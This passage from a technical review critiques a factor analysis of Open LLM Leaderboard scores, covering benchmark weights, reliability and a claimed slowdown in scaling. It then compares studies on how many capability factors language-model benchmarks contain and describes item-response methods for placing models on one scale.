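- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), 23 varied reasoning and language tasks
- MATH, competition problems, of which the leaderboard kept the hardest level
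- GPQA, science questions written by experts at PhD level
- MuSR, puzzles in stories of about 1,000 words, including murder mysteries
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options

The leaderboard corrected scores on four of its six benchmarks for guessing, so that a chance-level score became 0 and a perfect score 100. IFEval and MATH needed no correction, because language models write out their own answers on those benchmarks. Federiakin analysed the logits of the uncorrected scores in Study 2a and those of the corrected scores in Study 2b.

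| Benchmark | Loading, uncorrected | Loading, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.981 | 0.970 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| GPQA | 0.845 | 0.652 |
| MuSR | 0.604 | 0.547 |
| IFEval | 0.587 | 0.591 |
| MATH | 0.513 | 0.567 |

The pattern of loadings is roughly stable for five benchmarks but not for GPQA, although Federiakin describes it as stable without this exception. GPQA's unique variance doubles from 29 to 58 per cent, even though the language models gave the same answers. Many of them scored close to chance on GPQA, and the correction magnifies small differences between scores near chance.

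The leaderboard converts any raw score below chance to exactly 0, as its staff explained in reply to a question from Ilyasch2 in *Raw results to normalized results*. Federiakin's equations require scores strictly between 0 and 1, but he does not describe how he replaced the zeros.

One factor fits version 2 better than version 1, and adding residual covariances brings the fit within his limits:

| | Version 1 | Version 2, uncorrected | Version 2, corrected |
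|---|---|---|---|
| Residual covariances added | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| RMSEA | 0.304 → 0.209 | 0.134 → 0.057 | 0.092 → 0.052 |
| SRMR | 0.054 → 0.041 | 0.038 → 0.007 | 0.028 → 0.016 |
| CFI | 0.901 → 0.964 | 0.965 → 0.997 | 0.979 → 0.996 |
| TLI | 0.836 → 0.922 | 0.941 → 0.989 | 0.965 → 0.989 |

The improvement is less impressive than it looks because a one-factor model of six benchmarks has only 9 degrees of freedom, and the five extra parameters use up more than half of them. Federiakin also chose the parameters because they improved the fit to these data, then measured the fit on the same data. Version 2 had 4,576 language models when it closed to submissions in March 2025, according to Kearns, so testing the additions on the roughly 3,000 that Federiakin had not used would give better evidence.

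### Explaining the residual covariances

Federiakin found the links with the software, without having predicted any of them, and then looked for reasons. The table gives the residual correlations in version 2 and his explanations.

| Pair | Uncorrected | Corrected | Federiakin's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MuSR | 0.22 | 0.10 | Holding much context in mind (uncorrected); reasoning in several steps (corrected) |
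| IFEval and MuSR | −0.16 | −0.11 | Form against content (uncorrected); brief compliance against open-ended reasoning (corrected) |
| MATH and MMLU-Pro | 0.21 | none | Maths and science questions in MMLU-Pro |
| IFEval and GPQA | −0.21 | none | Form against content |
| IFEval and MATH | 0.12 | none | Handling technical notation such as LaTeX |
| BBH and MuSR | none | 0.23 | Reasoning in several steps |
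| GPQA and MMLU-Pro | none | 0.18 | Retrieving and applying knowledge |

Only two of the seven links appear in both analyses, and Federiakin explains both differently the second time. When he explains the link between GPQA and MMLU-Pro, he describes GPQA as a test of broad or general knowledge, whereas his data section says PhD-level experts wrote its questions. He admits that several links are hard to interpret and suggests that benchmark authors may define the abilities they test too vaguely, or that language models may represent the world differently from people. Merely rescaling the scores changed the links, which suggests a simpler reason, that some of them depend on the scale.

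Federiakin's estimates for the uncorrected scores imply that IFEval correlates positively with both GPQA (about 0.41) and MuSR (about 0.25). So here too, the negative links do not show a trade-off, although he writes that language models tend to excel either at IFEval or at GPQA and MuSR, but not both.

The mix of tuned and untuned language models on the leaderboard could also produce these links. Hugging Face notes that IFEval's format favours models tuned for chat over those that have only had their initial training. It also reports a case where tuning came with a loss of knowledge, in which the chat version of Llama-3-70B scored 4.92 on GPQA and the untuned version scored 19.67. Mixing the two kinds would then make models with high IFEval scores tend to score slightly lower on GPQA than the factor predicts. Federiakin says that benchmarks may work differently for different groups of models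 and recommends testing for this, but he fits one set of loadings to all the models.

There is direct evidence for another explanation of the link between IFEval and MATH. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the leaderboard had been marking correct maths answers wrong. A language model had to end with a fixed sentence containing its answer, and the grading program missed answers in any other form. It also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers. When Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 submissions with better software in February 2025, the average language model gained 61 correct answers out of 1,324, or 4.66 points. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen family and almost tripled for DeepSeek's.

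Federiakin's data predate the regrading. His MATH scores therefore partly measure whether a language model follows a prescribed format, which IFEval tests on purpose. This could explain the link between MATH and IFEval at least as well as LaTeX does, and could also account for some of the 74 per cent of MATH's variance that Study 2a treats as unique. Refitting the factor model to the regraded scores would show how much.

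### Which benchmarks decide the ranking

Federiakin says that factor scores rank language models on the "true common variance across all benchmarks". He does not publish each benchmark's weight, but readers can calculate it from his tables by dividing the standardised score's loading by its unique variance.

For version 1, the initial table gives ARC 87.6 per cent of the total weight. WinoGrande has 5.3 per cent, HellaSwag 3.2 and MMLU 2.7, and GSM8K and TruthfulQA have just over 1 per cent between them. The ranking by factor score is therefore almost a ranking by school science questions. ARC's exact share is uncertain because it depends on its tiny residual variance. Moving that variance up or down by one standard error changes the share to 80 or 96 per cent respectively. Including the two residual covariances also brings it to about 80 per cent.

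The weights for version 2 are less extreme. The next table uses the initial estimates for the corrected scores. Its last column applies them to Llama-2-7B, whose published scores appear in a forum post titled *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*. The model's average was 8.72, and its factor score under these estimates is −0.73.

| Benchmark | Share of weight | Llama-2-7B's score | Rise in factor score from 10 more points |
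|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 52.9% | 10.35 | 0.44 |
| MMLU-Pro | 35.2% | 9.57 | 0.26 |
| GPQA | 3.7% | 2.24 | 0.03 |
| IFEval | 3.0% | 25.19 | 0.01 |
| MATH | 2.7% | 1.21 | 0.02 |
| MuSR | 2.5% | 3.76 | 0.05 |

Ten more points on any of these benchmarks would raise the plain average by 1.67 points, but ten more points on BBH would raise the factor score about twenty times as much as ten more on MATH. BBH and MMLU-Pro together have 88 per cent of the weight in the factor score. Their combined share is similar for the uncorrected scores, at about 62 per cent for BBH and 25 per cent for MMLU-Pro.

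These weights are correct if a single factor underlies the six benchmarks. BBH combines 23 tasks and MMLU-Pro covers 14 fields, and Federiakin reasonably suggests that this breadth makes them the closest to general ability. But the other four benchmarks together have only an eighth of the weight, and readers could easily assume that all six contribute substantially to a ranking "on common variance".

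The low weights also have causes unrelated to how general a skill is. MATH had faulty grading, and many language models scored close to chance on GPQA. Both problems increase a benchmark's unique variance and reduce its weight. Better grading or stronger language models could change the weights considerably, even if the relation between maths and general ability stayed the same.

The factor score's low weight on MATH protects it well against errors in grading maths. Regrading moved many language models by 200 places or more in the ranking by average, although the top four stayed the same. If a language model's MATH score rises from 10 to 25 per cent because its answers are now read correctly, its average rises by 2.5 points but its factor score by only 0.01, assuming the loadings are unchanged. The factor score would rise just as little if the same gain came from learning more maths.

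### What the reported reliabilities measure

Federiakin reports a reliability of 0.579 for the uncorrected scores and 0.789 for the scores corrected for guessing. He uses these values, which come from the wrong coefficient, to conclude that the reliability of the uncorrected scores is relatively low, that uncorrected data give imprecise estimates of ability, and that correcting for guessing suppresses random noise.

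His formula is omega, which describes an equally weighted sum. Because he uses unstandardised loadings, it is a sum of logits. The loadings in his revised table for the uncorrected data add up to 3.43 and the variance of the sum is about 20.2, so omega is 3.43² / 20.2 = 0.58. The same calculation for the corrected data gives 0.78. Both values match his, apart from rounding and small differences between the fitted and observed variances.

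Nobody ranks language models by that sum, and one benchmark dominates it:

| Benchmark | Variance of logits, uncorrected | Variance of logits, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.05 | 9.05 |
| IFEval | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.39 | 1.45 |
| BBH | 0.19 | 1.02 |
| MuSR | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| GPQA | 0.03 | 6.09 |

MATH's standard deviation is about 3 logits. A score one standard deviation below its mean is 0.09 per cent, or about one problem out of 1,324, and a score one standard deviation above is 26 per cent. Before the correction, MATH contributes 83 per cent of the sum of the six benchmarks' variances, and most of its variance is unique, so the summed logits are a poor measure of the factor. The correction raises omega because it spreads out the logits of four other benchmarks and so reduces MATH's share of that sum, not because it reduces noise. With standardised logits, omega falls slightly,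 from 0.89 for the uncorrected scores to 0.87 for the corrected ones.

The factor scores have their own reliability, which can be calculated from the same tables. For the corrected data, the squared loadings divided by their residual variances add up to 28.26. The squared standard error is then 1 / (1 + 28.26) = 0.034, so the standard error is 0.18 and the reliability is 0.97. For the uncorrected data, the standard error is 0.16 and the reliability is 0.98. Taking 0.579 as the reliability of the factor scores would give a standard error of 0.65, about 3.5 times the correct value for the corrected data.

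Because of the sign error mentioned earlier, the middle expression of Federiakin's equation 14 would instead give a squared standard error of 1 / (1 − 28.26) = −0.037.

The reliability of 0.97 is correct only if the single-factor model and its loadings are correct. It is high because BBH and MMLU-Pro scores are closely correlated (the model implies a correlation of 0.93), but we cannot conclude from it that what the two benchmarks share is general ability.

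### Factor scores compared with averages

In Study 3, Federiakin plots factor scores against the leaderboard's averages. On version 1, the language models at the top stay there, while those in the middle can change rank considerably. This is expected when the two scores weight the benchmarks differently, because a language model that leads on every benchmark will lead under any positive weights, but those in the middle often reach similar averages through different strengths.

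He also finds that many neighbours in the ranking do not differ significantly, and his tables allow an estimate of how many. On version 2 with corrected scores, the difference between two factor scores has a standard error of 0.26, so it must exceed about 0.5 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. If factor scores are roughly normally distributed, a language model in the middle of the ranking does not differ significantly from about 600 of the other 1,542.

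Federiakin takes this as a warning against ranking by averages, but it applies to factor scores as well. The uncertainty is also only about the common factor. Two language models with averages of 20 and 21 did perform differently on these six benchmarks.

He also found that language models fine-tuned for chat or for a particular field more often had abnormally low factor scores. He suggests that the cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which further training damages earlier skills. This may well happen, but the logit makes such cases stand out. A drop in BBH from 10 to 2 per cent lowers the factor score by 0.93, while a drop from 40 to 32 per cent lowers it by 0.19, although both lower the average by the same amount.

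### Does the curve show that scaling was slowing down?

In those plots, factor scores rise more and more slowly as the average increases, both on version 1 and on version 2 with corrected scores. Federiakin calls this an inverted U, although the relation he describes flattens without turning down. In the paper's most ambitious claim, he infers that progress from scaling (making language models larger) was slowing and that the averages partly hid the slowdown. He cites a Reuters report by Hu and Tong (2024), *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, on unexpected delays in the pursuit of ever-bigger language models.

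The plots cannot support this, because both axes show summaries of the same six scores rather than time, size or computing power. A bend means only that the two summaries treat those scores differently.

The weights are enough to explain this on version 1. Ten more points on ARC raise the factor score by 0.63, while ten more points on GSM8K raise it by 0.003. Either gain adds 1.67 to the average. Hugging Face reported that language models had reached human level on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, which left less room for improvement on those benchmarks. The mean on GSM8K was only 30 per cent. If the stronger models kept improving on it, their averages would keep rising but their factor scores would hardly move. Readers could then mistake the ceiling on some benchmarks for a limit of the technology.

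On version 2, the logit itself makes the relationship between the average and the factor score nonlinear. A language model that goes from 5 to 15 per cent on both BBH and MMLU-Pro raises its factor score by 1.04, but going from 35 to 45 per cent on both raises it by only 0.36. Almost all the averages were in the range where this happens. The logit keeps getting flatter until a score reaches 50 per cent, and the best language model at the launch of version 2 averaged 43.02.

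Federiakin's results allow a test of this explanation, because he also analysed the uncorrected scores of the same 1,543 language models. With those scores, the relation was nearly straight. Typical uncorrected BBH scores ran from 36 to 58 per cent, where the logit is almost a straight line, compared with 9 to 42 per cent after the correction. A real slowdown should also appear in the uncorrected scores. Federiakin offers a similar explanation, comparing the bend to IRT models that penalise weak test-takers for probable guessing.

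His plots of performance against the number of parameters, the usual measure of a language model's size, are more relevant. They show performance levelling off among the largest language models, but they compare language models of different ages. Hugging Face observed a strong trend towards smaller language models that performed better, so a newer small one could match an older large one. Hugging Face's *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance* (2025) likewise identifies the weakest of the large, high-emission language models as older ones. A fair test of scaling would compare language models that differ in size but share a training method and release date.

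Federiakin also plots performance against carbon emissions. Hugging Face calculated these emissions from the energy it used to run the benchmarks on its own hardware, but Federiakin mistakenly describes them as emissions from training. A wordy model has higher emissions simply because it takes longer to answer.

Federiakin hedges his conclusion by listing other possible causes of the curve, including benchmarks that measure best near the middle of the ability range. He also mentions that OpenAI's newly announced o3 showed that performance could still improve significantly. Later evidence casts more doubt on the conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after. The faster growth began seven months before he downloaded his data.

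The index tracks the strongest systems, including closed ones that the leaderboard left out, so returns from size could still be diminishing among open language models. Hugging Face found that scores rose less than proportionally with emissions among official releases. Hu and Tong reported a problem specifically with ever-larger language models and said companies were turning to new training techniques in response. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning.

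## One factor or several

Federiakin assumed a single factor and then added residual covariances to fix the model's poor fit. Other researchers have asked how many factors benchmark scores contain, and their answers range from one to eight. These studies used different benchmarks, language models and rules for counting factors, so their answers conflict less than they seem to.

### The studies and their answers

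The early work used language models released up to the beginning of 2024. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed results from HELM, a broad suite of language tasks, and found three factors, which it named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reported a strong general factor like the one in human intelligence tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) condensed benchmark scores with PCA to predict performance on more complex tasks.

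Later studies are just as divided. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues extracted eight factors in *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), while Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh needed only one in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). In *Messier* (2026), Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues collected results for agents, which are language models with software that lets them browse, edit code or use other tools. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

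| Study | Language models | Scores | Method | Result | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis, Hull method | 3 factors, 82% of variance together | CFI 0.70, TLI 0.61, RMSEA 0.26 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Factor analysis with one general and one narrower factor | General factor 65.6% | CFI 0.984, TLI 0.977, RMSEA 0.089, SRMR 0.025 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | PCA | First component nearly 80%, first three about 97% | Does not apply to PCA |
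| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Factor analysis, Kaiser rule and 85% threshold | 8 factors | Unique variance at most 38% on any task |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis, parallel analysis | 1 factor, 75% | Loadings 0.77 to 0.94 |
| Krsteski and colleagues | 55 | 5 groups of agent benchmarks | PCA | First component 54.8%, 3 needed for 80% | Does not apply to PCA |
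| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | PCA, parallel analysis | First component about half, second borderline | Does not apply to PCA |

### The same correlations can give one factor or three

If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component accounts for r + (1 − r)/k of their variance. If the correlations are unequal but average r, that is the minimum share. The 27 tasks that Burnell and colleagues analysed correlate at 0.56 on average, so their first component accounts for at least 0.56 + 0.44/27, or about 58 per cent, of the variance. The first components in the agent data and in Epoch AI's data account for slightly less than that.

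Burnell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that capabilities are "not monolithic". Both descriptions are correct. They rotated their three factors, which spread the common variance over them in shares of 33, 31 and 17 per cent. They also let the factors correlate. Comprehension correlates at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, so these correlations contain a good part of what a general factor would capture.

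The evidence for the three factors themselves is weaker, because a few systems largely determine them. On the reasoning factor, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 3.58 and text-davinci-002 scored 3.11, while the next-highest language model scored 1.04. Those two models account for 78 per cent of the variance in the published reasoning scores. On the language-modelling factor, the small text-ada-001 scored −4.00 and alone accounts for 56 per cent of the variance.

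All three are versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI further trained to follow instructions. Across the 29 language models, instruction tuning correlates at 0.44 with the reasoning factor and at −0.50 with the language modelling factor. The split between the two factors may therefore reflect how one company tuned one family of models as much as it reflects language models in general. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and got nearly the same grouping of tasks, but they used the same 29 models.

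### Different stopping rules

Burnell and colleagues chose three factors with the Hull method, which stops adding factors when another would not improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters. Ilić and Gignac used parallel analysis, which indicated one factor, but a one-factor model fitted their data poorly, with a TLI of 0.814. A two-factor model raised the TLI only to 0.870 and gave one test an implausible loading of 1.07.

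Parallel analysis can easily miss a second factor when the first is very large. Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests correlate at 0.73 on average, so the first eigenvalue is at least 9 out of a total of 12, leaving less than 3 for the other eleven. The usual version of the method keeps a second factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the one expected by chance, which is about 1.2 with 591 language models. A second factor would therefore have to account for about 40 per cent of the remaining variance.

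In their correlation table, the seven tests of reading, knowledge and common sense correlate with one another at 0.91 on average. The five maths tests correlate with one another at 0.64 on average, the same as their average correlation with the other seven. There is therefore little sign of a separate maths factor, but the other seven tests share something that the single factor misses.

Ilić and Gignac therefore settled on a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some also load on a narrower one. Six tests load on a factor for knowledge and reading, with an average loading of 0.50. The general factor accounts for 65.6 per cent of the total variance, and the narrower factor adds at least 12 per cent. They also allowed three residual correlations, one of them because the software suggested it. They had planned to test a structure with four narrower factors beneath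 the general one, but it gave negative variances. They arrived at the final structure using the same data that produced the good fit in the table, so the fit needs checking on other language models.

Maimon and colleagues used a more generous rule to arrive at eight factors. They kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 and required the factors together to explain at least 85 per cent of the variance. If 44 tasks were uncorrelated, about 18 eigenvalues would still exceed 1 by chance in a sample of 60 language models. A strong shared factor lowers that number because it leaves less variance for the others, but with so few models relative to tasks, the rule does little to exclude spurious factors. The 85 per cent threshold also leads to more factors when tasks are diverse.

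Some of the eight factors look weakly supported. The sixth, which Maimon and colleagues call social and ethical judgment, has no listed loading above 0.38 in absolute value, so it explains at most 14 per cent of the variance in any listed task. Others are much better supported, such as the long-document factor, which has loadings of about 0.8 or more on eight reading and summarising tasks.

Maimon and colleagues tested whether their eight-factor solution was stable. When they left out a random 30 per cent of the language models, every factor stayed within 14 degrees of its original direction, and leaving out any one task turned the factors by at most 2.4 degrees. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, while nine or ten produced redundant ones. These results are good evidence that an analyst who extracts eight factors from similar data will find roughly the same eight.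 They are weaker evidence that eight is the right number, and Maimon and colleagues do not claim a unique correct resolution.

### Components and factors

The percentages differ partly because some are for components and others for factors. A mean correlation of 0.73 among twelve tests implies a first component that accounts for at least 75 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac's general factor accounts for 65.6 per cent on the same data, because their statistical model assigns some of the variance to the narrower factor and the individual tests. The 80 per cent in Ruan and colleagues' study is for a component, so the gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks. Ruan and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis by Ilić, which found a single factor accounting for 85 per cent on the Open LLM Leaderboard and on GLUE, an older suite of language tests.

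Ruan and colleagues had a different purpose, prediction, for which PCA is easier to defend. A weighted sum of observed scores can serve as a predictor even if it includes variance unique to each benchmark. Their first component is close to a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasises maths and coding, and the third emphasises programming. A small component can still be important for a particular use. The second and third together hold only about 17 per cent of the variance, yet programming mattered most when Ruan and colleagues predicted how well language models work as agents.

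Maimon and colleagues compared PCA and factor analysis. Beyond the first dimension, their components and factors had little in common, and the rankings of language models on corresponding dimensions correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73. They also compared both methods' scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For the 13 language models with Arena ratings, the average of the eight factor scores correlated with the ratings at 0.73, and the PCA equivalent at 0.28.

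They take this as support for factor analysis, but the plain average of the task scores did better than both, with a correlation of about 0.86. Maimon and colleagues attribute that to a few tasks that happen to resemble what Arena voters reward, one of which correlates with the ratings at 0.97. Another likely reason is that averaging eight factor scores gives the narrow sixth factor as much weight as the broad first one. All of these correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 13 language models.

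### The choice of benchmarks

Factor analysis can only find abilities that the benchmarks measure. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because HELM includes four tasks that score next-word prediction or grammar directly. Most leaderboards have no such tasks. Similarly, Ai2's BenchMIRT study found a separate safety dimension after including safety benchmarks.

The general factor in Ilić and Gignac's study comes from a narrow set of tests. Nine of the twelve are parts of MMLU, so they share a source and a four-option format. Any skill at handling that format adds to their correlations. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the tests are more alike than those in a full human intelligence battery, and that this may inflate the general factor. They add that even the verbal tests in the Wechsler scales, a standard human battery, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

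Haznitrama and colleagues used a more varied and more recent set of ten benchmarks, with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The tasks range from science questions to programming and work at a computer terminal. Loadings on the single factor run from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Because such varied tasks all load highly, shared format alone does not explain the factor.

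But they also built new tests that may fall outside it. One adapts Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a visual pattern. Among ten language models, accuracy on the image version correlated at 0.09 with an average of eleven standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Still, a set of ten benchmarks that included several visual puzzles might well have needed a second factor.

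The first component's share of the variance also depends on whether benchmarks are combined before the analysis. Krsteski and colleagues first combined theirs into five groups, such as programming and office work, and the first component explained 54.8 per cent of the variance. When they analysed the benchmarks separately, it explained only 25.0 to 33.5 per cent. Combining benchmarks averages out skills specific to each one, just as averaging items does within a parcel. The number of scores also has a direct effect, because the first of five components must explain at least 20 per cent of the variance even if the scores are unrelated, whereas the first of 28 could explain less than 4 per cent.

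### A wide range of ability raises every correlation

Suppose four older language models each score 20 or 30 on two benchmarks, one model for each combination of scores, and four newer models score 70 or 80 in the same pattern. Within each generation, the correlation between the two benchmarks is 0. Across all eight models it is 0.96, because every newer model scores higher than every older one on both benchmarks.

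The effect on a factor analysis can be just as large. In the next table, the benchmark-specific differences on each of ten benchmarks have a standard deviation of 10 points, and only the spread of general ability changes from row to row.

| Standard deviation due to general ability | Correlation between any two benchmarks | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.20 | 28% |
| 10 points | 0.50 | 55% |
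| 20 points | 0.80 | 82% |

The benchmark-specific skills are equally large in all three rows, but they account for a smaller share of the total when the sample contains both very weak and very strong systems. Choosing among the best current systems is closer to the first row, where the general factor is a poor guide to the individual benchmarks.

Most of the studies sampled models of widely varying size. The language models in Burnell and colleagues' study had between 0.4 and 530 billion parameters, and Ruan and colleagues deliberately combined 21 model families of different sizes. Kearns argues that the factors extracted from such samples are often proxies for model size.

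Differences in release date have a similar effect. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between categories. It warns that correlations are higher for benchmarks that cover a long period with few results, because language models released years apart differ on almost any task. The high correlation between categories therefore partly reflects progress over time. Calculating the correlations separately for each release year would remove much of this effect.

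### Missing scores and related language models

Leaderboards that run every test themselves have nearly complete tables, but collections of published results have many gaps, and how analysts fill those gaps can change the apparent number of factors. Krsteski and colleagues replaced each missing score with the benchmark's average. If results are missing at random, this multiplies every correlation between benchmarks by the share of results present.

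If nine benchmarks all correlated at 0.73, the first component would account for 76 per cent of the variance with complete data. It would account for 44 per cent if half the results were missing and filled in with averages, and for 27 per cent if three quarters were. Krsteski and colleagues' strictest analysis also had nine benchmarks, and it required a language model to have results on only two of them. Their broadest analysis had 169 language models and 28 benchmarks. Half of those benchmarks dropped out when they raised the minimum number of language models per benchmark from five to ten, so the columns for those benchmarks must have consisted almost entirely of filled-in averages.

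The range of 25.0 to 33.5 per cent therefore cannot show that agent benchmarks have little in common. Krsteski and colleagues also fitted a Rasch model, which uses only observed results, to the individual tasks. The resulting ability estimates ranked 74 language models much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

Epoch AI filled gaps in its table differently, by averaging the scores of the five most similar language models. This method preserves correlations better, but it can also exaggerate them, because each filled-in score follows patterns in the rest of the table. The first component had positive weights of similar size on most of the main benchmarks and accounted for about half the variance. The second component accounted for only slightly more variance than it would in random data.

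That second component gives positive weight to benchmarks where a language model operates a computer, does office tasks or plays the factory-building game Factorio. It gives negative weight to two vision benchmarks and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. It is named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI interprets the component as a sign of Anthropic's priorities. If that is right, developers can improve some abilities without improving all of them equally.

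Five versions of Claude share much of their training, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence that agentic skill and maths vary separately. A component estimated from related models like these can reflect how one developer's models differ from others, rather than a general distinction between the two abilities.

Ilić and Gignac tried hardest to limit this problem. They started with 3,862 language models from the Hugging Face leaderboard and removed those with nearly identical scores, along with some that had since disappeared from the site, which left 2,415. They then treated models of the same size as duplicates if 20 or fewer single-character edits would turn one name into the other, which left 591. The results were much the same in both samples and in an intermediate sample of 1,599, which suggests that close copies did not create the general factor. But the smaller samples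 are subsets of the largest, and two variants of one base system with quite different names would both have passed the last filter.

### Fitting four abilities at once

Multidimensional item response theory estimates several abilities for each language model from the same scores. In September 2026, a policy research group applied it to benchmark averages by extending the Epoch Capabilities Index from one ability to four:

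expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Each θ is an ability, and each a is the benchmark's loading on that ability, which must be positive. The difficulty d is the level the weighted abilities must reach for a score half-way between the guessing level c and 100 per cent. Actual scores scatter around the curve according to a beta distribution, with a separate noise level for each benchmark.

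This form is compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a benchmark has loadings of 1 on two abilities and 0 on the others, with d = 1 and no guessing. A language model with abilities of 2 and 0 has an expected score of 73 per cent, and so does one with abilities of 1 and 1.

In a non-compensatory form, a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, and the expected score is the product of a separate curve for each ability. This form may be more realistic for a task that requires both reading a diagram and solving an equation. With slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0, the uneven language model would score 0.88 × 0.50 = 44 per cent and the even one 0.73 × 0.73 = 53 per cent. When the researchers tried this form, the fitting procedure did not converge. A compromise between the two forms converged only under heavy constraints and predicted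 scores less well.

The procedure must estimate four abilities per test-taker from very little data. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist, an average of about six per test-taker. As with rotation in factor analysis, many combinations of abilities and loadings fit the scores about equally well. At first, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes.

The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The first concerns people, whom they had included as test-takers in nine groups, from average adults to committees of experts. On every ability, experts had to be at least as good as skilled generalists, and committees at least as good as their members. This alone still left two sets of axes. The second assumption made each new release in a family, such as Claude Opus, likely to be better than the last, with a larger expected gain after a longer interval. With both assumptions, all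 the runs agreed on the axes:

- fluid intelligence, which mainly reflects abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI
- scientific knowledge and reasoning, with benchmarks such as GPQA and FrontierMath
- agentic capabilities, with long tasks in software and freelance work
- legacy question answering, with older benchmarks such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ

The fourth axis may separate benchmarks from different periods rather than measure an ability, because nobody had run the benchmarks that define it most clearly on a language model newer than mid-2024. The positions of newer models on this axis therefore come from the assumption about families.

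Even with the axes agreed, the ten runs split between two solutions that fit the scores equally well. Six runs placed the human groups about 2.7 units higher on the agentic axis than the other four did, and the positions of 18 older or smaller language models also differed. In those six runs, the best language models reached the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026, while in the other four they were close to passing every human group. The positions of the leading language models relative to one another were nearly the same in both solutions.

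The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis, by about 1,000 units of log probability with a standard error of 33. About 107 of those units came from the two assumptions, measured against a four-axis version without them. This is the strongest statistical evidence here against a single axis, but the data include people as well as language models. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and GPQA questions nearly impossible, while the reverse is true for many language models, so one axis cannot rank both groups correctly. Refitting both versions without the human groups would show how much of the gain comes from differences among the language models.

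## Putting language models that took different benchmarks on one scale

Factor analysis needs a table in which nearly every language model has a score on nearly every benchmark. The Hugging Face leaderboard could supply one because its staff ran the same six benchmarks on every submission. Nobody does this for the strongest models. Their developers choose which results to publish, and benchmarks fall out of use once most new models score close to 100 per cent. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore share no benchmarks.

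Item response theory can compare two language models that took different benchmarks, because it estimates capability from whatever scores each model has. Epoch AI notes that educational testers originally used it to compare students who had sat different exams.

### Linking through shared benchmarks

Suppose an old language model, J, took only an easy benchmark, and a new model, L, took only a hard benchmark. A third model, K, took both. The table gives their invented scores, with the logit of each score in brackets.

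| Language model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| J | 73% (1) | not tested |
| K | 88% (2) | 27% (−1) |
| L | not tested | 50% (0) |

If both benchmarks follow the logistic curve with a slope of 1, the logit of a score equals capability minus difficulty. Setting the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 gives J a capability of 1 and K a capability of 2. K's logit on the hard benchmark is −1, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 3. L scored 50 per cent on it, so L's capability is also 3, two units above J's. The calculation also gives testable predictions for the missing scores, 95 per cent for L on the easy benchmark and 12 per cent for J on the hard one.

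K's scores alone are not enough to tell whether the hard benchmark has a slope of 1. With a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 2.5 and L's lead over J would shrink to 1.5. A second language model that took both benchmarks would help. If it scored 95 per cent on the easy one, its expected score on the hard one would be 50 per cent with a slope of 1 and 73 per cent with a slope of 2.

The comparison of J and L also depends on how typical K is. If K's developer had trained it for the hard benchmark and it had scored 50 per cent instead of 27, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall to 2. This would halve L's lead over J, even though both models' scores would be unchanged.

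More bridging language models reduce this problem, and longer chains make it worse. If the slopes are known and each logit misses the curve by a random amount with standard deviation s, the estimated difference in capability between two language models that took the same benchmark has a standard error of 1.4s. For two that took different benchmarks, the standard error is 2s with one bridging language model and 1.5s with ten. It rises to 3.5s if the comparison passes through five links in a row, each with a single bridge. Epoch AI includes a set of older benchmarks in its data, whose results help to connect early systems with recent ones.

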